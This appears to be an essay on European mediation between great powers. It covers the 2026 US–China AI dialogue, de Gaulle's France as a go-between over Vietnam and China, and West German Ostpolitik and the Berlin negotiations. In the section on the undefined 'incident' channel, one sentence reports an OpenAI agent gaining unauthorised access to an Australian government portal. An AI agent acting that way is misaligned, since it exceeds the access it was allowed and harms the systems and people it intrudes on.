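# European mediation between great powers: Cold War and Iran nuclear precedents for AI diplomacy

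## European mediation and the present AI talks between Washington and Beijing

European mediation between great powers means European governments, or officials acting for several of them, helping stronger states reach agreements with each other. During the Cold War, they helped the United States and the Soviet Union. In the long negotiation over Iran's nuclear programme, which began in 2003, they mediated between Washington and Tehran, and Russia and China joined the talks in 2006.

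In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a line for telling each other about serious AI incidents. They reached this agreement on their own, without a European mediator. It is unclear whether Europeans could help them agree on anything more, and most of the evidence comes from the Cold War and the Iran nuclear talks.

### The Cold War setting

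The Second World War left American and Soviet armies in the middle of Europe and no agreed settlement for the continent. The United States, Canada and ten West European states founded NATO in 1949, and the Soviet Union and its East European allies signed the Warsaw Pact in 1955. The line between the blocs ran through Germany, where the Federal Republic in the west and the German Democratic Republic in the east were both founded in 1949. Berlin, well inside the eastern state, was also divided. For two decades West German governments refused to recognise East Germany, so almost any question about Europe's borders was also a question about Germany's.

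Europeans on both sides of the Cold War lived where a war between the superpowers would probably start, so they had a strong reason to care about relations between Moscow and Washington, but little power over them. Most European states were middle powers, which have real diplomatic weight but cannot impose terms on a great power.

*Détente* was the easing of East–West tension from the 1960s to the late 1970s. It followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. In 1963 they set up a direct line between their capitals and agreed with Britain to ban nuclear tests everywhere but underground. They signed their first limits on strategic nuclear arms in 1972, and in 1975 thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act, a politically but not legally binding text on security, trade and human contacts. Détente between the superpowers largely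 ended when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan at the end of 1979. The Europeans had pursued their own détente at the same time, focused less on missiles than on borders, trade and families split between East and West, and Washington did not always welcome it.

### What a third party can do

People use "mediation" loosely for several different jobs. Strictly, a *mediator* helps two others agree and has no stake of its own in the outcome. Very few European governments fit that definition. The nearest were neutral and non-aligned states such as Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, which were outside both alliances but still wanted things from a settlement of their own continent. A *broker* also helps others agree but has its own interests in the result, often because it is an ally of one side. Most of the European governments that matter here were brokers. Britain, Italy, France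 and West Germany all belonged to NATO, and Soviet leaders were likely to keep that in mind.

Being allied with one side can both hurt and help a mediator. A Soviet leader could suspect that a West German visitor was speaking for Washington, and officials in Washington could suspect that he was not. But an ally has some chance of changing its partner's mind, which a neutral usually lacks, and this may be the main reason the other side talks to it.

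Other terms describe what the third party does, whatever its interests. A *convener* supplies the place, the invitation or the chair. Sometimes it supplies only the place, as when American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. One Chinese and two American officials chaired that meeting, Pakistan Today reported in *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Estonia recently did more when its permanent representative to the United Nations, Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance with Egriselda López of El Salvador, also in Geneva, on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

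An *agenda-setter* gets the great powers to discuss a topic, or to keep discussing it when they would otherwise have dropped it. A *message carrier* takes proposals between parties who do not meet or do not trust each other, and needs only a reputation for repeating things accurately. Europeans literally carried messages on the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, whose cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A *coordinator* manages a negotiation in which several states are on the same side by holding the draft, calling the meetings and keeping the group together. The European Union's chief diplomat did this for the six powers that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the JCPOA.

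One government can do several of these jobs in the same negotiation, but they require very different amounts of trust. A great power that would never accept a European government as a broker may not object to meeting in Europe.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China had already held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. The American team came from the National Security Council and the State and Commerce Departments, and the Chinese team from the foreign ministry and several technology and planning agencies. The Chinese side objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector and argued that the UN should be the main channel for governing the technology, Pakistan Today reported. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, wrote in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety") that the two countries held no formal AI dialogue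 in the next two years (肖, 2026). When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should talk about AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

Trade officials took this up in September. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification mechanism for national security incidents and wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. China had made a point of raising American export controls in Geneva, but US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said they were not on the agenda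 when the two sides discussed AI.

Each government then published its own text. The American one is a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which came out late on Friday 25 September. The Chinese State Council published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both, and they match almost clause for clause. Both describe the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The differences are these:

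| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is only Trump's preferred term for AI, so the American text does not limit the talks to machines smarter than people. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference between "by" and "in" matters even less, though an October meeting would have satisfied only the text that says "by".

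A bigger problem with both texts is that neither government has defined an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted the omission in the American fact sheet, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was also unclear what notifications each side would owe the other. In New York, Bessent referred to "national security incidents", which is narrower than the phrase in either published text. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese government website, an American official could not tell from the two texts whether to use the line. Something similar happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews.

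Bessent described the plan more fully on 10 November, at the sixtieth anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quoted him at some length in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from shared risks and to prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also said they were setting up a direct channel for promptly warning each other of serious incidents, which suggests that the channel was not yet working. The Hong Kong news service etnet reported in *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026) that in the same speech he warned against "any illusions" about the two countries' differences and said that competition would continue.

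On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That may turn out to be the most important thing they agreed all year, but it rests largely on Bessent's account, since no written statement issued after the talks included it (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

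A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said at the time that they had agreed to set one up, but both summit texts refer to a "next exchange", which fits the Chinese account better. The Taiwanese newspaper group UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a further round for the 27th, evidently of November, and were preparing it within the trade talks. On 24 November, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described that round as due within the month in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Neither report confirms that the round took place.

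The arrangement is bilateral. The two governments wrote it, two senior economic officials run it, and the published AI passages mention no third state or international body. This is deliberate, at least on the American side. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Those statements rule out a treaty body or a world regulator. On their face, they do not rule out a government that offers a venue, carries a draft or suggests a definition of "incident", and any European role would have to be of that kind.

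### Six conditions to check

The list below sets out what would have to be true for a European government to be useful. It is a working checklist for comparing the cases, from de Gaulle's France to the Iran talks. It does not come from an established theory of mediation, and others could reasonably choose different conditions. Europeans got involved in all of these cases, so the cases offer little evidence about the occasions when the great powers managed without them. A condition can hold at the start of a negotiation and fail ten years later, so for each case it matters when a condition held as well as whether it did.

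1. **Both powers gain from a deal.** A third party can make an agreement cheaper or easier to sell at home. It cannot supply an interest that one side lacks. The test is whether each power, by its own lights, would be worse off with no agreement.

2. **Both accept the European part.** Acceptance can be grudging, or no more than a decision not to object. A broker from one alliance needs it twice over, from the rival and from its own ally.

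3. **Europeans hold something the parties want.** This might be recognition of a border, trade, technology, money, expertise or simply a trusted place to meet. Goodwill alone does not count, because a great power can find that elsewhere.

4. **Europeans agree among themselves.** If one European government offers easier terms than the others, a great power can deal with that one and ignore the rest.

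5. **Compliance can be checked.** Satellites could count missile silos and inspectors could visit enrichment plants. The understanding on military AI shows how hard this may be for software: Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how it would work. An uncheckable promise may still change behaviour, but a third party has little to offer in holding anyone to it.

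6. **Europeans can deliver their side without another power's consent.** Suppose Europeans promise trade or investment, and a great power can punish the companies that would provide it. The promise then lasts only as long as that power allows, as European governments found with Iran after 2018.

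## France's independent line under de Gaulle, 1958–1969

Charles de Gaulle, who had led the Free French during the Second World War, returned to power in May 1958 and governed France until April 1969. He wanted a Europe that was not run by the two superpowers. By the mid-1960s France was still an American ally but also had working contacts in Moscow, Beijing and Hanoi, so France is a good test of whether an independent ally can be a useful go-between.

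### What de Gaulle wanted and what he did

Martin (2014), in *Untying the Gaullian Knot*, a study of French foreign policy from 1963 to 1968, argues that de Gaulle had the connected aims of restoring France's independence, above all in defence, and replacing the Cold War order with one that had more than two centres of power. He envisaged that, in the long run, American troops would leave the continent, the Soviet Union would give up East Germany and its hold on Eastern Europe, and Germany would reunite. France and the Soviet Union would keep Germany in check, a union of West European states would balance the Soviet Union, and the United States would be the guarantor of last resort.

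De Gaulle was an odd candidate for mediator. He feared a war between the superpowers, but he also feared that they would settle Europe's affairs between themselves, so he did not want them to reach just any agreement.

De Gaulle hosted his first major summit in May 1960, when the American, Soviet and British leaders came to Paris to discuss Berlin and disarmament. Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane two weeks earlier, and Nikita Khrushchev would not continue unless President Eisenhower apologised. Eisenhower refused, and the summit collapsed before it had properly begun. De Gaulle sided with Eisenhower, as he did with Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis two years later. According to Martin, he concluded from Cuba that neither superpower wanted to fight and that the Americans would not risk nuclear war for Europe. If so, France had a reason to pursue an independent policy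 and some freedom to do so.

On 27 January 1964 France recognised the People's Republic of China, while the United States still recognised the government on Taiwan as China's. Torikata, in *Reexamining de Gaulle's Peace Initiative on the Vietnam War*, links the timing to Vietnam, because French officials thought no settlement in Southeast Asia could last without Beijing. The United States had twelve days' notice of the decision and protested.

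De Gaulle wrote to President Lyndon Johnson on 7 March 1966 that France would stay in the Atlantic Alliance but leave NATO's integrated military command. French troops in Germany would leave NATO command on 1 July, and foreign troops and headquarters had to leave France by 1 April 1967. He wanted to do this before he went to Moscow in June. If he had waited, Martin points out, his opponents could have called the withdrawal part of a deal with the Kremlin. In Moscow the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between the Kremlin and the Élysée, a smaller version of the one between the superpowers.

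On 1 September 1966, de Gaulle spoke to about a hundred thousand people in Phnom Penh, Cambodia. He called the fighting in South Vietnam a war of national resistance and said the United States could not win it by force. He said negotiations depended on the United States first committing to withdraw by a fixed date, and added that France would not try to mediate for now.

### Messages to Hanoi

From August 1963, de Gaulle proposed a plan for Vietnam that he called neutralisation. The outside powers would withdraw and promise not to interfere, and the Vietnamese would choose their own government. French officials accepted that all of Vietnam might become communist, because they expected it to be nationalist first and to keep its distance from China, much as Yugoslavia did from the Soviet Union. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations thought neutralisation would mean defeat.

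The Americans asked for French help several times. In July 1964 Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked Paris to persuade Hanoi and Beijing to pull out of the Vietnam conflict. The French answered that this had no chance unless Washington accepted neutralisation. In February 1965, Torikata reports, Foreign Minister Maurice Couve de Murville brought Johnson a significant concession from Hanoi, which would no longer insist that American troops leave before talks began. He wanted movement on neutralisation in return, but Johnson refused. That May the American embassy asked the French foreign ministry to sound out Hanoi again, and the ministry declined.

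France carried some messages between Washington and Hanoi during the Vietnam War. In the summer of 1965 a senior French diplomat, Etienne Manac'h, put an American envoy in touch with Hanoi's commercial representative in Paris. In July 1966 Jean Sainteny, a former colonial official whom Ho Chi Minh trusted, went to Hanoi for de Gaulle and asked for better treatment of American prisoners. Hanoi agreed, told him to let the Americans know, and stopped bringing the prisoners to trial. This was about the most tangible result of French diplomacy in the war, although the UN secretary-general and others were also pressing Hanoi on this that month.

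A week before the Phnom Penh speech, Rusk asked Couve de Murville to pass on another message that the United States firmly intended to withdraw once North Vietnamese interference ended, and that secret reciprocal steps might be enough. De Gaulle gave his speech without acting on the request. Torikata found no document explaining why, but the foreign ministry's Indochina specialist had written that the message could not possibly change Hanoi's mind. When Averell Harriman, Johnson's ambassador-at-large, later asked Sainteny to carry messages, de Gaulle forbade it. He said that the letter came from Harriman, not Johnson, and that the Americans had not yet left Vietnam.

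France's independence gave it access to Hanoi, but de Gaulle's government mostly would not use that access on America's behalf. It wanted a say in the terms, and de Gaulle seems to have thought that merely carrying messages was beneath France unless Washington first moved towards his plan.

In June 1967 two French scientists acting as private citizens, Herbert Marcovich and Raymond Aubrac, offered Henry Kissinger their help as go-betweens with Hanoi. Kissinger was then a Harvard professor who advised the Johnson administration on the Vietnam War. Aubrac was an old friend of Ho Chi Minh and had been in the wartime Resistance. De Gaulle tolerated the attempt, which the Americans code-named Pennsylvania, as long as it did not involve his government.

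By mid-1967 the gap between Washington and Hanoi was much smaller. Hanoi had earlier demanded an American withdrawal and acceptance of its political terms before any talks. Now an end to the bombing seemed to be the only condition left, according to *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 4*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war.

On 17 and 18 August Kissinger gave Marcovich and Aubrac an American offer to stop bombing if this led promptly to productive talks and if North Vietnam did not take advantage of the pause. The two men thought the second "if" would put Hanoi off, and suggested a phrase that Kissinger translated as "with the understanding that". Washington agreed to the change, according to *286. Editorial Note* in the State Department's published record, *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

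American aircraft bombed Hanoi heavily in the following days, North Vietnam refused the two men visas, and the exchange ended in October without direct talks. Hanoi was already preparing the offensive it launched in January 1968, so an essay on the site Almendron may be too generous in describing Pennsylvania as coming "tantalizingly close to success". This is the clearest case in which Frenchmen changed the wording of an American offer, though neither man represented the French government.

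### Paris as a meeting place

The United States and North Vietnam agreed to talk in the spring of 1968, then spent a month arguing about where to meet. Hanoi proposed Paris on 3 May and Johnson accepted. North Vietnam already had a mission in the city, and although it would not meet in the capital of a loyal American ally, de Gaulle's criticism of the war had made France acceptable. The Americans could accept Paris because France was still an ally, and few other cities would have suited both governments.

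The first session of the Paris talks took place on 13 May, the same day that French trade unions joined the student revolt with a general strike. The New Republic's *Report On Paris Talks From 1968* (1968) said that officials in Paris could barely discuss the talks for ten minutes without returning to "the drama of de Gaulle and his attackers". France provided the city and its security but took no part in the negotiations. Hosting also made it hard for de Gaulle to go on denouncing American policy in Vietnam while the Americans were negotiating in his capital.

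French help became more personal in the secret talks that ran alongside the official ones. The diplomat Philip Habib recalled in the American Foreign Service Association's *1960s—More Talk than Peace* that Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, had Vernon Walters, the American military attaché in Paris, arrange them. Kissinger first met the North Vietnamese secretly in August 1969, in Sainteny's Paris apartment, and the talks continued, with interruptions, until the agreement of January 1973. Paris hosted the talks, but the negotiations were between Washington and Hanoi.

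### The route to Beijing

Nixon visited Paris soon after he took office. *President Richard Nixon's Daily Diary* (1969) records that he met de Gaulle at the Trianon in Versailles on the morning of 1 March, first alone and then with both men's advisers. De Gaulle urged him to seek détente with China as well as the Soviet Union, and to leave Vietnam quickly, according to an article by a former member of Nixon's staff on History News Network. Vietnam was their only major disagreement. After lunch Nixon told de Gaulle in confidence when he expected to announce his decision on missile defence, as an American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1969) records. De Gaulle resigned eight weeks later after losing a referendum, so he had little time to follow up on any of this.

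The United States had no embassy in Beijing and wanted a private way to reach Chinese leaders. Paris was an obvious candidate because China had kept an ambassador there since 1964. In 1970 the Americans used Walters to propose a regular channel and offered to send a senior envoy to Paris, according to a declassified chronology that the CIA published. Kissinger also tried to make contact through Sainteny, who knew people at the Chinese embassy.

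The Chinese answered through Pakistan. President Yahya Khan carried an American message to Beijing late in 1970, and his ambassador in Washington brought the replies to the White House by hand because Yahya did not trust coded cables. Kissinger recalled in Time's *The China Connection* that the ambassador would not leave the first reply, so the ambassador had to dictate it. On 27 April 1971 Kissinger was about to try Sainteny again when the Pakistani ambassador arrived with Zhou Enlai's reply to an earlier message, according to Songramer Notebook's *Kissinger's secret trip to china*. That reply led to Kissinger's secret visit to Beijing in July.

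Paris became the regular channel only then. The State Department's *Documents on China, 1969–1972* shows that on 20 July Nixon's deputy national security adviser, Alexander Haig, sent Walters messages for Zhou and arranged for Kissinger to meet the Chinese ambassador, Huang Chen, on the 25th. Walters usually met Huang at the ambassador's house in Neuilly, a suburb of Paris.

Besides arranging travel, Kissinger used the line to discuss the crisis between India and Pakistan and to pass the Chinese other news that would give them a stake in the new relationship, according to the National Security Archive. In September 1971 the Chinese used it to complain about a "two Chinas" resolution that the United States had put forward at the UN, and they told Walters that they would delay the announcement of Kissinger's next visit until 5 October, according to the State Department's summary of the *Memorandum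 for the Record* (1971). Walters reported that he and Huang had met forty-five times by the end of his posting.

De Gaulle's recognition of China in 1964 made the American-Chinese meetings in Neuilly possible, since without it China would have had no ambassador there. French officials took no part in the meetings. Other countries also had embassies in Beijing, and at the most important stage of the opening between the United States and China, both sides preferred to use Pakistan's.

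### Moscow and Prague

De Gaulle's opening to the East was least successful on Germany, the issue he cared about most. He hoped the Soviet Union would one day let Germany reunite, but Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept two German states. In 1966 he refused to recognise East Germany, and they refused to discuss giving it up. Soviet leaders valued his criticism of Washington, but France could not offer them the limits on American nuclear weapons that they most needed from the West.

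When war threatened in the Middle East in May 1967, de Gaulle proposed that France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union deal with it together. The Soviet government turned him down, and in June Premier Alexei Kosygin met President Johnson in New Jersey without France or Britain. A year later France declined to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the two superpowers had largely drafted. These dealings came close to the joint superpower rule that de Gaulle had feared.

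De Gaulle had slightly more freedom in dealing with the smaller Warsaw Pact states, but Moscow limited that too. When he visited Romania in May 1968, President Nicolae Ceaușescu asked him to remove a reference to the two "hegemonies" from a speech, for fear of offending the Soviets. At home, the strikes ruined the prosperity his diplomacy rested on. According to Martin, France's reserves fell from $6.9 billion in April to just under $4 billion in November.

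On the night of 20 August 1968, Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia to end its reforms. De Gaulle condemned the invasion but expected the Russians and Czechs to find a compromise, after which détente could resume "one step at a time", as The Spectator (1968) reported from Paris. Détente did resume, but between Washington and Moscow. The invasion had prevented a summit Johnson planned, yet the superpowers began talks on strategic weapons in November 1969. Martin thinks the invasion ended any hope de Gaulle had of overcoming the Cold War order, because it showed that the Kremlin would not loosen its hold on Eastern Europe.

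### Forerunner or messenger

Many French historians see de Gaulle as a forerunner of détente. Maurice Vaïsse, for example, argues that de Gaulle sincerely thought a world with several powers would be more stable, and that his advice on Vietnam came from France's defeats in Indochina and Algeria. Martin credits him with establishing that détente should come before German reunification, and says that his example inspired Nixon's approach to China and West German chancellor Willy Brandt's eastern policy.

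Others are less impressed. The American scholar Marianna Sullivan argues that criticising Washington over Vietnam was itself de Gaulle's policy, and that he was not really trying to bring about talks. In *De Gaulle, l'Amérique et l'Alliance atlantique*, Frédéric Bozo (1994) concludes from the American archives that France's withdrawal from NATO's integrated command, de Gaulle's most dramatic step towards a Europe without blocs, clarified relations between France and the United States and, paradoxically, strengthened NATO's cohesion.

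Torikata takes a middle position, arguing that de Gaulle began by trying to prevent trouble in the alliance and later cared more about his standing in the Third World and the Eastern bloc. She counts it as a success that the Americans kept asking France to carry messages, and says that no other country had comparable relations with everyone involved in the Vietnam War. She seems right about France's access, but her evidence for its influence is weaker. De Gaulle told Huang Chen in May 1966 that France had no direct leverage over the conflict except through Cambodia and its encouragement of Vietnamese independence. And when Beijing wanted to send Washington a warning about Vietnam in 1965, it chose Britain as its most reliable channel, according to research she cites.

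Judging by these three episodes, the messenger reading describes de Gaulle's brokering more accurately. The forerunner reading concerns whether others later took up his ideas, and even there it is hard to know how much they owed to him. Nixon had argued in print in October 1967, more than a year before the Versailles talks, that the world could not leave China isolated forever, so de Gaulle was probably encouraging a man who had already made up his mind.

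## West German Ostpolitik and American unease, 1969–1973

West Germany had fewer contacts in the East than de Gaulle but much more to offer Soviet leaders. For twenty years its governments had refused to accept the borders that followed the Second World War, and only they could give up that claim. Between 1970 and 1972 Chancellor Willy Brandt gave up most of it in treaties with the Soviet Union, Poland and East Germany, under a policy known as *Ostpolitik*, or eastern policy. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger distrusted the policy, but it needed their cooperation because the United States was one of the four powers responsible for Berlin.

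### Bahr's idea

Brandt was mayor of West Berlin when East Germany built the Wall in August 1961. The American and West German governments protested and did little else. *Making the Best of a Bad Job* (Reeves 2014), a study of the Berlin negotiations, traces Ostpolitik to that failure, which convinced Brandt and his press secretary, Egon Bahr, that the old policy would never end Germany's division.

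Bahr explained his alternative at a Protestant academy in Tutzing, Bavaria, on 15 July 1963. Bonn had insisted on free elections throughout Germany as the first step to reunification. In *Change through Rapprochement*, Bahr (1963) called this hopelessly antiquated. He argued that the Soviet Union would not let East Germany go if that strengthened the West, so trying to topple the East German government was futile, and it was an illusion to expect economic trouble to bring it down. Change could come only from the people already in charge there, with Soviet consent. Bahr saw the Wall as a sign that they were afraid. If West Germany eased that fear, they might one day see a looser border as a tolerable risk, and in the meantime trade could make life easier for ordinary East Germans.

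Bahr presented "change through rapprochement" as the German part of President Kennedy's "strategy for peace", which accepted the status quo for the time being in order to overcome it later. He recalled that he had not felt brave when he dictated the phrase, according to a speech published by the German Federal Foreign Office. One objection is that a government that feels safer may have less reason to change. Kissinger raised it in 1970, warning Nixon that recognition might simply strengthen the East German regime.

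### What Moscow wanted from Bonn

West Germany maintained that Germany's legal borders were still those of December 1937. It therefore did not accept that the land east of the Oder and Neisse rivers, which Poland had held since 1945, was finally Polish. It also refused diplomatic relations with any state that recognised East Germany, except the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders wanted West Germany to drop both positions and to treat West Berlin as a separate entity.

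France had accepted the Oder–Neisse line in 1959, but this did not settle the border question because the territorial claim was West Germany's. Martin Hillenbrand, the State Department's senior official for Europe, told Nixon in February 1970 that the French could see the Germans "have more to offer than they do", according to the State Department's documentary volume *Germany and Berlin, 1969–1972*. Three days later, Georges Pompidou, de Gaulle's successor, told Nixon that the Germans also depended on the Soviets. He said other Western countries only wanted the Russians to leave them alone, while the Germans needed Soviet goodwill for any hope of reunification.

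The Bundestag, West Germany's parliament, elected Brandt chancellor on 21 October 1969 with 251 votes, two more than he needed. His Social Democrats governed with the small Free Democratic Party. A week later he declared that two states existed in Germany but that they were not foreign countries to each other. In November his government signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Moscow had also wanted.

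### What Nixon and Kissinger feared

Brandt had also said that ties with the United States were strong enough to support "a more independent policy". According to the State Department volume, Kissinger wrote beside a report of this remark, "We will come to regret German 'flexibility'".

Kissinger gave Nixon a fuller argument on 16 February 1970. He did not doubt Brandt's loyalty to the West and saw no great danger while Bonn was negotiating over borders. But he worried that once Moscow had the recognition it wanted, it could tell the West Germans that further improvement in relations depended on loosening their Western ties, and by then they would have invested too much to walk away easily. Brandt might be finished politically if the policy failed, and even if it succeeded, it might create momentum that nobody in Bonn could control. Nixon thought this "a very perceptive piece".

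Hillenbrand disagreed in a letter that February. He argued that West Germany would stay in the Western camp only if it was content there, so Washington should not appear to be blocking an understanding with the East. He also thought that neither Moscow nor East Berlin was flexible enough to offer Bonn anything that would tempt it out of NATO. He was right about that, although Kissinger had only warned of a risk.

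Nixon's objections were more partisan. Reeves reports that when Kissinger suggested in July 1970 that the survival of Brandt's government was probably in America's interest, Nixon wrote on the memorandum, "Any non-socialist government would be better". Bahr also aroused much personal distrust, and Kissinger called him a "lizard" on the telephone.

In public the administration was polite and noncommittal. Before Brandt's first visit as chancellor, Kissinger sent Secretary of State William Rogers a memorandum, dated 8 April 1970, on what American officials should say. They were to endorse the goal of normal relations with the East and expect full consultation in advance. If a particular step affected American rights in Berlin and in Germany as a whole, they would reserve judgment until Bonn had consulted them. They would neither endorse nor oppose other steps.

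### The line between Bahr and Kissinger

Bahr came to Washington on 13 October 1969, a week before Brandt took office. After his official talks he left the White House by the front door and came back through the basement to meet Kissinger. They agreed on a confidential back channel that bypassed both foreign ministries. Ten days later Nixon used it to tell Brandt that American–Soviet strategic arms talks would begin in Helsinki.

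At first the channel disappointed Kissinger, who complained in January that the Germans used it only to announce what they were about to do. Even this advance notice was useful, because surprise was a large part of the friction. That month the West German foreign ministry gave American diplomats two hours to comment on its reply to a Soviet complaint about Berlin, and extended the deadline only when the Americans objected.

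Bahr also tried to influence American policy through the channel. At the end of January 1970 he began talks in Moscow with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and told him which improvements West Germany wanted in Berlin. On 20 February he sent Kissinger the list and added that the three Western powers should not ask the Soviets for less.

Bahr also had a private line to Moscow. According to the Wilson Center's *The Secret Side of Ostpolitik*, Lednev, a Soviet go-between with cover as a journalist, approached him after Brandt wrote to Premier Kosygin in November 1969, and the two men stayed in contact until 1982. Few officials had private access to the leadership of both superpowers, and this made Bahr more useful to each.

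### Moscow and Warsaw, 1970

Bahr planned to negotiate with the Soviet Union first, then Poland, then East Germany. This order made sense because Moscow could overrule East German objections. Earlier talks between West Germany and the Soviet Union had stalled because Moscow in effect demanded recognition of East Germany.

Brandt's small majority became an argument in the negotiations. According to a report that reached the White House, Bahr meant to tell Gromyko that if the talks failed, the Free Democrats would lose a state election in June, which could bring down the government in Bonn. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's adviser on Europe, could not tell whether Brandt or the Soviets had more to lose.

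West Germany and the Soviet Union signed the Moscow Treaty on 12 August 1970. They renounced force and declared all European borders inviolable, including the Oder–Neisse line and the border between the two German states. "Inviolable" ruled out changing a border by force but not by agreement, a distinction Bonn defended again in the Helsinki negotiations. The West German government also gave the Soviets a letter stating that the treaty did not conflict with its aim of German unity.

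The treaty with Poland followed on 7 December 1970 and confirmed the Oder–Neisse line as Poland's western border. On 3 February, Poland's ambassador had asked Kissinger to tell Bonn that the United States wanted the border settled. Kissinger answered only that the United States would not obstruct an understanding between Poland and West Germany. Within about a week, West German diplomats were asking whether the White House had come out in favour of recognising the line, because Polish officials had reported the conversation that way. Sonnenfeldt complained to the Polish embassy that this made private conversations very difficult.

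### How Berlin tied the treaties together

The Moscow Treaty did nothing for West Berlin, which depended on road, rail and canal routes across East Germany. Bonn could not negotiate about the city, because the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union still held legal authority there. So Brandt's government used linkage and refused to ratify the treaty until the four powers had reached a satisfactory agreement on Berlin.

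This put pressure on Moscow to make concessions, but it also put pressure on Washington. Nixon and Kissinger thought a good agreement would be extremely hard to get and feared that the Western powers would be negotiating from weakness. If the talks failed, West Germans might blame the Americans for the loss of the treaties.

Bonn also had leverage because the Soviet Union wanted a European security conference, which would make little sense without West Germany. In his memoirs, Brandt compared a conference without the West Germans to a wedding at which half of the couple fails to turn up (quoted in Hakkarainen 2011, *A State of Peace in Europe*, a history of West German policy on the conference). Bonn at first wanted to make a settlement with East Germany a condition for the conference. By the end of 1970 NATO had in effect dropped that condition but still required an agreement on Berlin.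 In September 1971 Brandt told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that a timely Berlin agreement would clear the way for preparations to begin.

Moscow responded to Bonn's condition with the reverse demand. In the autumn of 1971 it refused to sign the final protocol, which would bring the Berlin agreement into force, until Bonn had ratified the Moscow Treaty, so each side could now block the agreement the other wanted.

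### Rush, Bahr and Falin

The four-power talks began in March 1970, when the American, British and French ambassadors to West Germany met Pyotr Abrasimov, the Soviet ambassador to East Germany, in West Berlin. The Western governments wanted secure civilian access and easier movement within the city. The Soviet government wanted to reduce West Germany's political presence there, and the talks made little progress that year. Bonn proposed making them more like a conference. Pauls (1970), the West German ambassador in Washington, reported in *Botschafter Pauls, Washington, an das Auswärtige Amt* that Kissinger asked him in December what this meant. Pauls replied that his government had in mind one or two weeks of successive sessions.

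In October 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon against bilateral talks with Moscow on Berlin, arguing that the Soviets would use them to turn the allies against each other. Early in 1971 he began such talks with the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin. Reeves attributes the change mainly to Nixon's desire for a summit in Moscow and his need for a foreign policy success before the 1972 election. The State Department's *Preface* to its Berlin documents adds that the White House could now link progress on Berlin to strategic arms, the summit and the Middle East.

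The detailed negotiations took place in Bonn, where the American ambassador, Kenneth Rush, met secretly with Bahr and Valentin Falin, the new Soviet ambassador to West Germany. Rush and Bahr sent their reports to Kissinger through an American naval officer in Frankfurt. The messages used the code names "Sunshine" for Kissinger, "Snow" for Rush, "Fog" for Bahr and "Thunder" for Falin, according to the State Department. Rush also attended the official talks in Berlin with Abrasimov, who represented the Soviet Union, sometimes only a few days after having dinner with Falin.

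The British and French did not know about this group. In May 1971 Haig, Kissinger's deputy, told Rush and Bahr that Moscow seemed to accept the general approach but that Britain and France had not yet agreed to it. He let Rush and Bahr decide whether to give the Soviets more drafts in the meantime, as a State Department editorial note shows. Bahr was therefore helping to decide what the Soviets would see before Britain and France had approved it, even though his country, West Germany, had no seat in the four-power talks.

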